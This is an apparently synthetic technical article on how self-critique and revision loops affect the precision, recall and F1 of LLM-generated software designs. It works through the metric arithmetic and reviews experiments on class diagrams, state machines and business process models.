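# Self-Critique and Revision Loops in LLM-Generated Designs: Effects on Recall and Precision

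## Revision loops, and how a generated design is scored

Large language models can turn a written description of a system into a design: a diagram of what the system must track, a chart of the states a machine passes through, a formal specification, or the program itself. The results are uneven. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), a systematic review, cites at least nine studies that report invented elements, wrong relationships or missing parts. A revision loop is meant to correct such faults. The model writes a draft, a critic (often the same model under another prompt) lists its faults, and the model uses the list to rewrite the draft. The loop can run once or several times.

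Revision loops can improve a design by adding parts it should have had, which raises recall, or by removing parts it should not have had, which raises precision. A loop that improves one may leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Which one improves depends largely on the critic's instructions and on whether anything besides the model, such as a compiler or a rule checker, inspects the design.

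### One loop, step by step

Take an invented example, built on the four classes that *MoRe* (2026), a system for generating and refining class diagrams, uses for its own illustration. A class diagram shows kinds of thing (classes), the facts recorded about them (attributes) and the relationships between them. The requirements read:

> A company has departments and offices. Each department has a name, occupies one office and employs several people, one of whom manages it. The company records each employee's name and job title.

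An expert might draw this with 12 elements: four classes (Company, Department, Office, Employee), three attributes (the department's name, and the employee's name and job title) and five relationships. The relationships are company to department, company to office, department to office, and two between department and employee, one for employing and one for managing. This is the reference design, which is never included in the model's input.

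Given the requirements, the model drafts a design with nine elements. The draft includes three of the required classes, all three attributes, and the relationships from company to department and from department to its employees. It omits the office class, the two relationships that involve it, and any record of who manages a department. It also gives the company an address, which the requirements don't mention.

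For the critique, a second prompt gives the model the requirements and the draft and instructs it to look for faults. Suppose the model responds that the diagram needs a class for offices and a way to record a department's manager.

**The revision.** A third prompt contains all of the above and asks for a better diagram. The model adds Office with its two relationships. To represent the manager, it adds a Manager class, an inheritance link that makes Manager a kind of Employee, and a relationship from Manager to Department. The diagram now has 15 elements. The address remains because the critique did not mention it.

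**The stopping rule.** The critique and revision steps repeat until a stopping condition is met. The simplest is a fixed number of rounds; another is a critique that finds nothing more to fix. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, treat the stopping condition as the structural difference between two kinds of system. A "generator-critic" stops when the output is judged good enough, which in practice is usually after one or two passes. A "self-heal loop" continues until an outside verifier, such as a test suite, passes. In the example, a second critique might well find that every requirement now has a place in the diagram, and the loop would end with the address intact.

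### Where the idea came from

The basic loop comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). One model drafts, gives feedback and refines, with a separate prompt for each step and no further training. Each refinement prompt includes all the earlier drafts and their feedback, so the model can see its past mistakes. The loop runs for at most four rounds, and ends earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal. The feedback prompt includes examples of criticism that identifies a particular phrase and proposes a specific change. When ChatGPT was asked to reverse a text's sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

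One of the seven tasks that Madaan and colleagues tested resembles generating a design. The model had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, and was scored on the share that appeared. Averaged over ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all models from 2022 and 2023, this share rose from 29.0% to 49.7% in three rounds. Madaan and colleagues suggest that the task gained so much because a first attempt has so many chances to miss something. The score measures recall and did not penalize surplus words, so this early success for revision loops shows only that they can add what was missing.

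*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a separate evaluator to the loop. An "actor" model attempts the task, and the evaluator scores the attempt, often as just pass or fail. A third model then writes a short account of what went wrong. The last one to three accounts are kept in memory and given to the actor before its next attempt. For programming tasks, the model wrote up to six unit tests, an interpreter ran them, and the model was given its previous function, the test results and its own reflection. This raised GPT-4's scores on most of the programming benchmarks, but on one set of hard problems, the same loop without the tests did worse than no loop.

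### Self-critique, outside checks and starting again

These systems differ in where their feedback comes from, and that difference matters for all the later evidence. In self-critique, the model that wrote the draft also gives the feedback, with no outside information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) named this setting "intrinsic self-correction". An outside check is feedback from something other than that model. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) lists other trained models, tools, knowledge sources and evaluation metrics. Reflexion's unit tests fall between the two, because an interpreter determines whether the code passes but the model chooses what to test.

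An outside check is also limited by the information it receives. *MoRe* includes a checker with ten rules, which look for problems such as duplicate relationships or an enumeration (a fixed list of values) that no attribute uses. Such a checker can inspect the form of the company diagram very reliably, but it cannot determine that the company needs offices, because that fact is in the requirements and the checker reads only the diagram.

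Some experiments let the loop use the right answer. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this oracle information. They include Reflexion's question-answering runs in this category because the environment compared each answer with the answer key and reported whether it matched. Such results carry over badly to practice, because anyone who already had the reference design would not need to generate one.

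A revision loop should also work from an existing draft rather than make a fresh attempt. In household tasks such as finding a mug in a simulated room, Reflexion resets the room after a failure and the model starts again with its notes in memory, so it carries over a lesson but no draft. Kamoi and colleagues exclude methods that sample several answers and pick one by vote or ranking, because those methods don't refine any of the answers.

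In practice, revising an answer is hard to distinguish from generating a new one. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, their own answers to 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions and let them keep or change each one. For four of the five, the second pass was statistically indistinguishable from answering afresh; Claude 3.5 Sonnet got slightly worse. Whether self-critique works at all is therefore disputed, though in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found clear gains with newer models when the models could check an answer against explicit constraints. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5's revisions in the word game Codenames amounted to replacement. It changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score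 fell. A model that revises a diagram this way can lose correct elements that nobody had criticised.

### Precision, recall and F1

Scoring starts by pairing the elements of the generated design with those of the reference design. A generated element with a partner is a true positive (TP) and one without a partner is a false positive (FP). A reference element that the generated design lacks is a false negative (FN). Then:

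- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of generated elements that match the reference
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of reference elements that the generated design contains
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two

The reference diagram for the company has 12 elements. The draft has nine, eight of which match the reference. The revision adds three elements for offices, which match, and three for the manager, which do not, so 11 of its 15 elements match.

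| | Elements | Matched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Revision | 15 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

F1 alone shows a modest improvement, even though precision and recall moved in opposite directions. An F1 recomputed from published averages can also differ slightly from the reported one. *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (Abdulkarim, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean precision of 0.713 and a mean recall of 0.450 for GPT-4o's single-prompt designs. The harmonic mean of those two figures is 0.552, but the reported F1 is 0.543, presumably because it is an average of the F1 scores of eight separate designs.

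The definitions also help explain why the critic's instructions matter. A critic can check whether each requirement appears in the diagram, which would catch recall errors such as the missing office. It can instead check whether the requirements justify each element of the diagram, which would mostly catch precision errors such as the address.

*MCeT* (Ahmed, Song and colleagues, 2025) runs two checks on sequence diagrams, which show the messages that parts of a system send each other. One check starts from the requirements and the other from the diagram's elements. On 16 diagrams, using GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, the requirements check raised 161 issues, of which 88% were real, while the elements check raised 75, of which 40% were real. *MCeT* attributes the difference to the fact that a single message, unlike a single requirement, makes sense only in context. If this holds more widely,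 critics of this kind are better equipped to find what is missing from a design than what is surplus. However, the evidence comes from one small model and one type of diagram, and *MoRe* reflects nearly the opposite concern. Its prompts leave out the search for missing implied classes to avoid raising too many false alarms.

### The matcher

All these scores depend on the pairing, which a person or a program has to do. In *From What to How*, He, Chen and Cao (2026) had two authors compare each class diagram with the reference, accepting synonyms and ignoring trivial operations. Abdulkarim and colleagues had one author grade each method's output by hand, and counted two elements as equal if they stood for the same concept. *NOMAD* (2025), a multi-agent system for class diagrams, has a strict mode in which a relationship matches only if its source class, target class and type all agree.

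*MoRe* uses an algorithm that converts each class's name and contents into a vector representing their meaning. It pairs two classes if the similarity of their vectors exceeds 0.6 and each is the other's closest remaining candidate. The threshold comes from a pilot experiment, and according to the paper, a lower one tends to favour weaker methods.

In most matchers, one mismatch can cause others. *MoRe* matches two relationships only if the classes at both ends already match. In the state-machine study, a transition attached to an unmatched state counts as a false positive, and so do its conditions and actions. The rule is reasonable, since a transition to a state that should not exist is worth little, but it means that one decision about whether a state matches, right or wrong, can change how several other elements are scored.

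Making Manager a kind of Employee may not be wrong, since it is an ordinary way to draw a department's manager and many experts would do it. Against the 12-element reference, this choice adds three false positives and leaves one false negative, and the revision lowers precision from 0.89 to 0.73. If the expert who drew the reference had made the same choice, the reference would have 14 elements, and the same revision would raise precision from 0.89 to 0.93 (14/15), with a recall of 1.00.

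Abdulkarim and colleagues note that two or more state machines may correctly model the same behaviour, and Ahmed and colleagues object to scoring against a formal reference because it marks valid alternatives as wrong. *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (2026) reports that the need for implicit classes and management classes remained partly a matter of subjective judgement even after several rounds of review. Recognising synonyms does not solve this, because valid designs can differ in structure as well as vocabulary. The systematic review accepts precision and recall only when matching criteria are clear and references have consistent granularity, which is a demanding condition. Precision may fall after revision because the model added useless elements, or because it added sensible ones that the expert happened to draw differently, and the only way to tell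 is to inspect the unmatched elements.

### Programs

This difficulty is smaller for code. Two correct programs can have almost no lines in common, so researchers score programs with tests instead of a reference list of parts. He and colleagues use both methods in one benchmark of 30 Java projects. They score class diagrams by precision, recall and F1, and programs by Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated solutions passes all the tests. A test accepts any structure that behaves correctly, so a program would not score lower for including a Manager class.

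Tests can also provide an external check on each draft during the revision loop, whereas *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* found that diagram work lacks comparable tools for automatic feedback. However, a pass rate does not measure precision and recall separately. A test can fail because a function is missing or because it is faulty, and a program can pass every test even if it contains a lot of code that nobody asked for.

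## How adding and deleting elements changes precision and recall

Precision and recall are ratios of counts, so the effect of a revision on both follows from how many elements it added or deleted and how many of those were right. "Right" here means only that the element matches the reference design. Let r be the number of elements in the reference, d the number in the draft, and m the number that match. Recall is m/r and precision is m/d. Substituting these into the harmonic mean gives

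F1 = 2m / (d + r)

or twice the matches divided by the combined size of the two designs. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derive an equivalent formula, and *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) describes it as the overlap of two sets divided by their average size.

### The threshold rules

Suppose a design has *d* elements, *m* of which match, and a revision adds *a* more, of which a share *q* match. The design now has *d* + *a* elements, and *m* + *qa* of them match.

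- Recall becomes (m + qa) / r. The reference has not changed and the number of matches cannot have shrunk, so additions never lower recall.
- Precision becomes (m + qa) / (d + a). This is a weighted average of the draft's precision and q, so it rises only if q is higher than the draft's precision.
- F1 becomes 2(m + qa) / (d + r + a). The revision has added 2qa to the top of the fraction and a to the bottom, which raises the fraction only if 2qa/a, or 2q, exceeds its old value. F1 therefore rises whenever q is above F1/2.

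If a revision deletes b elements and a share w of them is wrong, the design loses (1 − w)b matches, so recall cannot rise. Precision rises only if w is above the draft's error rate, which is 1 minus its precision. F1 rises only if 1 − w, the share of deleted elements that were right, is below half the draft's F1.

| | Recall | Precision rises if | F1 rises if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions | never falls | share right > precision | share right > F1/2 |
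| Deletions | never rises | share wrong > 1 − precision | share right < F1/2 |

In the company diagram, for example, the revision added six elements, and three of them were correct. Precision fell because this proportion, 0.5, is below the draft's precision of 0.89, but F1 rose because it is above 0.38, half the draft's F1 of 0.76.

The rules assume that changing one element doesn't affect the other matches, but matchers don't guarantee this. Under *MoRe*'s matching, for instance, a newly added class can take over the reference class that an older one had matched. The older class's relationships then lose their match too, so the addition lowers recall. Partial credit can also make the F1/2 rule only approximate. *Comparing Domain-Model Similarity Metrics Against Human Expert Ratings* (2026) distinguishes exact, equivalent and partial matches, and sums the scores separately over the generated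 elements and the reference elements. When the two sums differ, there is no single m to use in the rule.

### An example with 50 elements

In a hypothetical example, a reference design has 50 elements and a draft has 40, of which 30 are right. One revision adds ten elements, five of them right. Another revision of the same draft deletes six elements, four of them wrong.

| | Elements | Matched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
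|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.667 |
| After ten additions | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| After six deletions | 34 | 28 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.667 |

Adding or deleting elements leaves F1 unchanged when the share of them that is correct equals half of F1, which is one third here. Half of the added elements were correct, so F1 rose even though precision fell. Exactly one third of the deleted elements were correct, so F1 did not change, although the critic was right about deletions twice as often as it was wrong.

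The asymmetry between adding and deleting comes from how much each single change affects F1. Adding a correct element to the draft raises F1 from 0.667 to 0.681, and adding a wrong one lowers it to 0.659, so one correct addition makes up for about two wrong ones. Deleting a wrong element raises F1 only to 0.674, while deleting a correct one lowers it to 0.652, so one wrong deletion cancels about two correct ones.

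Because most of the draft is right, a critic has to be selective for its deletions to improve F1. If it deleted elements at random, on average a quarter of them would be wrong and precision would stay the same. Any critic that does better than chance raises precision, but to raise F1 it must flag wrong elements at more than six times the rate at which it flags right ones. The six deletions removed four of the ten wrong elements (40%) and two of the 30 right ones (6.7%), a ratio of exactly six, so they left F1 unchanged.

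This draft also has more to gain from additions than from deletions. It is missing 20 elements and has only 10 wrong ones. Perfect additions would raise F1 to 0.91, and perfect deletions would raise it to 0.75. The same holds for any draft whose precision is higher than its recall, since such a draft is smaller than the reference and is therefore missing more elements than it has wrong.

Published scores from before and after a revision also show roughly how many elements it added, net of deletions, and how many of those were right, because recall divided by precision equals d/r, the size of the design relative to the reference. When Abdulkarim and colleagues had GPT-4o (2024) revise its state machines, recall rose from 0.45 to 0.61 and precision stayed at 0.71, so the net additions were right about as often as the elements in the drafts.

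### What a rise in F1 is worth

F1 is at most 1, so F1/2 is at most one half. For any imperfect design, adding elements of which half are correct therefore raises F1, and deleting elements of which half are correct lowers it.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, when the probability of each candidate being right is known, a system maximises F1 by including exactly those candidates whose probability is at least half of the best F1 it can reach. A system that cannot distinguish between its candidates at all maximises expected F1 by including every one, however rare the right ones are. Lipton and colleagues describe this behaviour as potentially undesirable. For example, a model that listed 30 conceivable classes but had no information about which belonged in the diagram would maximise expected F1 by drawing all 30.

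The threshold also depends on the rest of the design. An element with a 40% chance of being right is worth adding to a draft with an F1 of 0.60, where the threshold is 30%, but not to one with an F1 of 0.90, where it is 45%. An average over several designs can therefore hide gains on weak drafts and losses on strong ones. *NOMAD* scores classes, attributes and relationships separately, so each type has its own threshold.

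F1 doesn't account for how much work each error creates for the people who use the design. If an engineer needs an hour to find and remove a wrong class but only five minutes to add a missing one, a revision loop can raise F1 while increasing the time needed to correct the design. A variant called F0.5 gives precision more weight, and it reverses the ranking in the example. The draft scores 0.714 on F0.5, the version with ten additions 0.700, and the version with six deletions 0.753. A study's choice of metric can therefore determine whether additive or subtractive revision scores higher.

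This matters more if models tend to add elements anyway. *More is More* (2024) gave models of that period tasks that they could solve by adding or removing something, such as making two Lego towers the same height. Most added a brick to the shorter tower instead of taking one from the taller. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to cut when they improved summaries. Where models do favor adding, F1 penalizes it only lightly, so a gain in F1 alone is weak evidence that the critic can judge what belongs in the design.

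### Repeated passes

Suppose each pass finds a given missing element with probability p, independently of the other passes, and nothing that a pass adds is later lost. The chance that k passes all overlook the element is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Long before language models, researchers used models of this type to decide how many people should test an interface or inspect a program. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted a closely related model, a Poisson process, to 11 studies.

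Wrong elements accumulate by the same formula if there is a fixed set of tempting mistakes, each with its own chance of being added on every pass. In the earlier draft with 20 missing elements, if p is 0.25, the first pass finds five on average. The middle columns below show the average outcome if there are also 20 tempting mistakes, each with a 0.25 chance of being added on every pass. The last two columns instead assume that the model never runs out of mistakes and adds five new ones on every pass.

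| Passes | Recall | Precision, 20 possible mistakes | F1 | Precision, five new mistakes per pass | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.721 | 0.66 | 0.713 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.735 | 0.62 | 0.713 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.751 | 0.56 | 0.695 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.765 | 0.45 | 0.615 |

If the number of possible mistakes is limited, each pass adds equal numbers of right and wrong elements, and F1 keeps rising. If it is unlimited, F1 levels off after two or three passes and then falls, because the loop runs out of missing elements to add but can keep adding wrong ones. The second case seems closer to design work, where the reference is finite but one could invent an almost endless number of classes. It also gives a rule for stopping once the share of right elements among the latest additions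 drops below F1/2. Nobody can measure that share directly without the reference, but someone could estimate it by checking a sample of the additions.

### Where the formula fails

The best recent test of the formula is Dong (2026), *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, in which GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, read 110 faulty programs and 150 correct ones eight times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs, and the faulty ones were hard cases because they had all passed the tests that the auditor could see. One reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight readings flagged 30.0%, fewer than the roughly 60% expected if readings were independent and all faults equally easy to find.

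False alarms accumulated along with correct detections, as assumed in the model. After eight readings, the auditor had flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. From the second reading to the eighth, the ratio stayed at about 1.7 points of recall for each point of false alarms. A critic that deleted elements at these rates would do poorly. It would remove three of the ten wrong elements in the 40-element draft and about five of the 30 right ones, which would raise precision to 0.78 but lower F1 to 0.61.

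*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports results that appear more encouraging, but they leave out any error that the checker always overlooked. Its system used GPT-5.4 to write answers and GPT-4.1-mini, a small 2025 model, to check each claim against the guidelines. A single run caught between 36% and 41% of the confirmed false claims, and three runs together caught between 71% and 80%. The formula predicts 73% to 80% for three runs. The list of confirmed false claims contains only claims that at least one run had flagged, so it excludes the errors that would make the formula fail.

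**Unequal difficulty.** Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that if success rates differ from item to item, the formula applied to the average rate gives an upper bound. Suppose ten of the draft's 20 missing elements each have a 0.5 chance of being found per pass, and the other ten are impossible to find. The average is still 0.25 and the first pass still finds five, but three passes bring recall to 0.78 instead of 0.83, and no number of passes takes it above 0.80. In less extreme mixtures, recall has no such ceiling but rises slowly. If the success rates follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for probabilities, the share still missing after n passes shrinks in proportion to n^−α, where a small α means that many elements are very hard to find. At α = 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many passes. For software inspection, *A Comprehensive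 Evaluation* (2001) likewise recommends models in which some defects are easier to detect than others.

Dong's data contain something like an impossible group. Six auditors, including several Claude and GPT models, failed to flag 32 of the 110 faulty programs in forty readings. Two models rated an earlier, larger set of 57 missed programs and agreed that in 44 of them the specification never settled the behaviour the hidden tests required. The counterpart in a design is an element that the expert chose to draw but the requirements never called for, so rereading the requirements will not reveal it.

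Much of the correlation between passes arises because some items are harder than others. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Across questions, the errors of two attempts by the same model had a correlation of 0.906. When errors were measured relative to the average error on each question, the correlation fell to between −0.010 and +0.032, so the attempts were independent apart from the shared difficulty of the questions. The correlation between different models was lower, at about 0.59, which suggests that switching to a different critic finds more than asking the same one again. Dong's figures fit this but also show the drawback of false positives, since 20 readings pooled from three auditors flagged 48.2% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones.

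A revision loop adds another source of correlation because each pass reads what earlier passes wrote. A procedure called gleaning tries to make use of this. *post-graph-rag* (2026), a system that extracts entities and relationships from text, shows the model what it has already found, prompts it only for what it missed, and merges the results. This revision step only adds elements, and the system pairs it with fixed rules that reject malformed records. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) similarly combines adding and deleting. Using three model reviewers instead of one found more of the key bugs, and a validator then removed some of the false alarms.

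### Replacements and losses

The formula also assumes that each pass only adds elements. Many revisions replace or rename elements, and each replacement is both a deletion and an addition. Replacement keeps the design the same size, so precision, recall and F1 all move in the same direction, and they rise if the new elements are right more often than the ones they replaced. Suppose the critic who deleted six elements from the draft had instead replaced them with six others, three of them right. The design would have 31 matches among 40 elements, and F1 would rise to 0.689, whereas deletion alone left it unchanged. If the matcher accepts an element's new name as a synonym of the old one, renaming has no effect on the scores.

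Replacing elements can also lower recall, which adding elements alone cannot do. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), where models looked for errors in documents and code, a single review had a precision of 26.2% and a recall of 28.3%. With a second review pass, they were 21.0% and 22.7%. Since recall fell, the second pass cannot have only added findings. The number of findings per review hardly changed (5.6 and 5.5), which is consistent with the second pass replacing correct findings with incorrect ones.

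Replacing an element can also change whether the elements that depend on it are correct. The eight reference designs that Abdulkarim and colleagues used contain 77 states and 166 transitions, so correcting one state can correct several transitions, and a mistaken replacement can make several wrong.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, supply a model that allows for losses. They treat each answer as right or wrong and assume two fixed probabilities: that a right answer survives a round of self-correction (call it s), and that a wrong one becomes right (call it c). Accuracy after each round is then s times the old accuracy plus c times the old error rate. It converges to

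c / (1 − s + c)

wherever it started. With s = 1 this ceiling is 100%, and the model reduces to the repeated-pass formula. Yang and colleagues tested it over five rounds on eight models from 2023 and 2024, among them GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and the predicted curves fitted well.

The same equation can describe recall if a reference element counts as "right" when the design contains it. If each pass adds a quarter of the missing elements in the 50-element example, as before, but also removes 5% of the right ones, recall after three passes is 0.75 instead of 0.83. Further passes can't raise it above 0.83 (0.25/0.30), and a draft that began with a recall of 0.90 would lose recall with every pass. A better draft has more right elements to lose and fewer missing ones to add, so a loop that helps a weak model can harm a strong one even if the critic's error rates stay the same.

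## Experiments in which revision raised recall

A revision loop can raise recall only if the draft left something out, and first drafts often omit far more than they invent. In *Query2Diagram*, Baryshnikov, Alekseev and Nikolenko (2026) gave models a source file and asked for a diagram answering a developer's question about it, such as which event listeners a class sets up. Two experts judged every node in 48 diagrams per model. A node counted as right if the answer needed it or if it helped a reader follow the answer, and as wrong if it was irrelevant or had no basis in the code.

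GPT-4o drew 245 nodes, of which 232 were right, for a precision of 0.947. It missed nearly 300 relevant nodes, for a recall of only 0.439. Claude 3.5 Sonnet similarly had a precision of 0.954 and a recall of 0.587. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, before any further training, was more balanced, with a precision of 0.754 and a recall of 0.778. It drew more than twice as many nodes as GPT-4o and got 134 of them wrong. All three models date from 2024.

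The recall figures are estimates, because no expert drew a reference diagram. For each question, Baryshnikov and colleagues took the largest number of relevant nodes that any tested model had found and counted any shortfall from that number as a model's omissions. A node that every model overlooked doesn't count as missing, so true recall is probably lower. However, the prompt allowed models to leave out boilerplate, and some of the missing nodes were helpful rather than essential. On the essential nodes alone, GPT-4o's recall was 0.580.

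He and colleagues found largely the opposite when they tested seven models, released between November 2023 and January 2025, on DesBench, their benchmark of 30 Java projects. When the models had both a description of the domain and a list of functional requirements, recall was higher than precision for classes in six of the seven, for attributes in six, and for inheritance links in all seven. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.88 on classes. For associations, the ordinary relationships between classes, precision was higher than recall in six of the seven models. GPT-4o mini, for example, had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.51.

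These designs are small, averaging six or seven classes, and He and colleagues had edited the descriptions for clarity, which probably made most of the classes easy to find. The models' errors fit this explanation. One model drew Dog and Cat as kinds of Pet, then repeated that information in a separate list of pet types. Another left out an Enrollment class linking students to courses. The system needs this class to record a course score, but it does not appear in the description. A loop that only adds elements would suit the associations in these drafts better than the classes.

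### Reworking a draft state machine

The most detailed evidence that revision can raise recall comes from the state-machine study by Abdulkarim and colleagues. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight exercises from an undergraduate modelling course, including a dishwasher, a chess clock and a bread maker. The eight reference designs contain 393 elements in total, including states, transitions, guards (conditions that must hold before a transition can happen), actions (what the system does during a transition) and several ways of grouping states.

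In the procedure that resembles a revision loop, the model first writes a complete state machine in response to a single prompt. It then goes through the design again in stages, with separate prompts for states and events, parts of the machine that run in parallel, transitions and their guards, actions, and so on, in that order. Each stage produces tables that go into the next prompt. Every prompt also ends with the original draft, described as the work of a "helpful colleague". A rule-based program merges the results, and if it can't process a stage's output for some type of element, it keeps the last version that worked.

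This is guided rework rather than pure self-critique, because the model never lists faults in the draft and the researchers decided in advance what each stage would look for. They also ran the same stages without a draft, and a different procedure that takes one event at a time and identifies the states in which it can occur.

| Procedure | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | Claude 3.5 Sonnet precision | Claude 3.5 Sonnet recall |
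|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt (the draft) | 0.713 | 0.450 | 0.793 | 0.638 |
| Draft reworked in stages | 0.711 | 0.614 | 0.637 | 0.647 |
| Same stages, no draft | 0.656 | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.512 |
| One event at a time, no draft | 0.267 | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.654 |

GPT-4o's 16-point gain in recall cost almost no precision, and its F1 rose from 0.543 to 0.656. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recall rose by one point, precision fell by almost 16, and F1 dropped from 0.703 to 0.634. The difference is easier to see as counts per 100 elements in the reference designs:

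| | Right | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, draft | 45 | 18 | 55 |
| GPT-4o, reworked | 61 | 25 | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, draft | 64 | 17 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reworked | 65 | 37 | 35 |

GPT-4o made about 23 net additions, of which about 70% were correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made about 21, of which about 4% were correct. By the threshold rules, F1 rises if the correct share is above 27% for GPT-4o's drafts and 35% for Claude's, so GPT-4o was well above its threshold and Claude was well below. The counts are approximate because the published scores are averages over problems of different sizes. They are also net figures, so Claude's revision may, for example, have found a dozen missing elements and lost eleven that the draft had right.

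As with the 40-element draft in the earlier example, additions could improve GPT-4o's draft more than deletions could. Perfect additions would have raised its F1 to 0.92, and perfect deletions only to 0.62. Claude's draft had about as many wrong elements but 19 fewer missing ones, so there were fewer elements for the same procedure to add.

#### What the stages and the draft contributed

The gain in recall seems to have come from the stages and not from having a draft to revise. Without a draft, GPT-4o reached a recall of 0.627 in the same stages, slightly higher than with one. Having a draft raised precision from 0.656 to 0.711. Anyone who compared only the draft and the reworked version would credit revision with a gain in recall that the model could also have reached by starting again with better prompts.

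For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding the draft to the stages raised both precision and recall by about 13 points over the stages alone. Precision was still far below that of the draft itself, and the best choice for Claude was to keep the original draft.

The scores for each type of element suggest that the useful additions were actions. GPT-4o's drafts matched none of the 67 actions in the reference designs, but after revision its F1 on actions was 0.34. Claude's F1 on actions also rose, from 0.16 to 0.34, although its scores for states, transitions and guards fell. Asking directly for a type of element that the draft neglected may therefore help even when revising the other elements makes them worse.

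The event-by-event procedure produced the highest recall for both models, but GPT-4o generated about 258 elements for every 100 in the reference designs, and Claude about 321. Per 100 reference elements, GPT-4o produced roughly seven more correct elements with this procedure than in its reworked drafts, but also more than 160 additional wrong ones. Abdulkarim and colleagues had expected the procedure to do well because state machines are built around events.

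#### How far to trust the comparison

Abdulkarim and colleagues classify Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a reasoning model and suggest that the stages interfered with its step-by-step reasoning. The label is doubtful because Anthropic first offered an extended reasoning mode with the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More plausibly, they also suggest that Claude was particularly good at code. The single prompt asked for the design in Umple, a modelling language that looks like code, whereas the stages asked for tables, so part of Claude's loss may have come from the change of format.

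The procedures also differed in other ways. The single prompt included three worked examples, while the staged prompts included two, and the stages used many more model calls. One author graded all the output of a given procedure, so different people may have graded the drafts and the reworked designs. If one grader was stricter, the difference in grading would look like a change in quality.

At least one of the paper's averages also appears to omit a problem. Each reference design contains exactly one history state, a marker that lets a machine resume where it left off, so average recall on history states over eight problems must be a multiple of 0.125. The paper reports 0.429 for GPT-4o's drafts, which is three sevenths. The figures for drafts and reworked designs may therefore not cover quite the same set of problems. The 16-point gain is a good reason to expect that staged rework can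 raise recall, but with only eight problems and no significance test, it is a poor estimate of how much.

### Self-revision of business process models

An earlier experiment is closer to the basic loop because the LLM reviewed its own draft with very little guidance. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Business Process Modeling*, Kourani, Berti and colleagues (2024) had LLMs turn written descriptions of 20 procedures, such as university enrolment, into formal models of which steps can follow which. They then asked each LLM to compare its process model with the description and improve it "only where genuinely beneficial", and told it that returning the process model unchanged was acceptable.

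| Model | Average before | Average after | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.87 | +0.14 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.29 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.81 | +0.84 | −0.03 |

The weaker models gained more, and the largest gains were much bigger than the largest losses. But most of GPT-4o's average gain of 0.05 came from one of the 20 processes, which improved by 0.84 and so added 0.042 to the average. The draft for that process must have scored 0.16 or less, so it was close to useless. The other 19 processes improved by about 0.01 on average.

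These scores can't establish that recall rose, because each is the harmonic mean of fitness and precision, and Kourani and colleagues published only the combined score for this experiment. Fitness, which corresponds to recall, measures how well the generated model can reproduce the sequences of steps that the reference allows. Precision falls if the generated model also allows sequences that the reference doesn't. The researchers also supplied the names of all the steps, in random order, so that the generated models would use the same labels as the reference. The main task was therefore to arrange known steps, with little opportunity to discover missing ones.

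The same study tested an alternative to revision. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four separate drafts of each process and chose the one it judged best, which raised the average to 0.91, higher than it reached by revising. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose poorly among its own drafts, averaging 0.72, so revision worked better for that model. Writing and judging four drafts takes more computation than revising one, but the result for Gemini 1.5 Pro suggests that writing new drafts may help more than revising the first.

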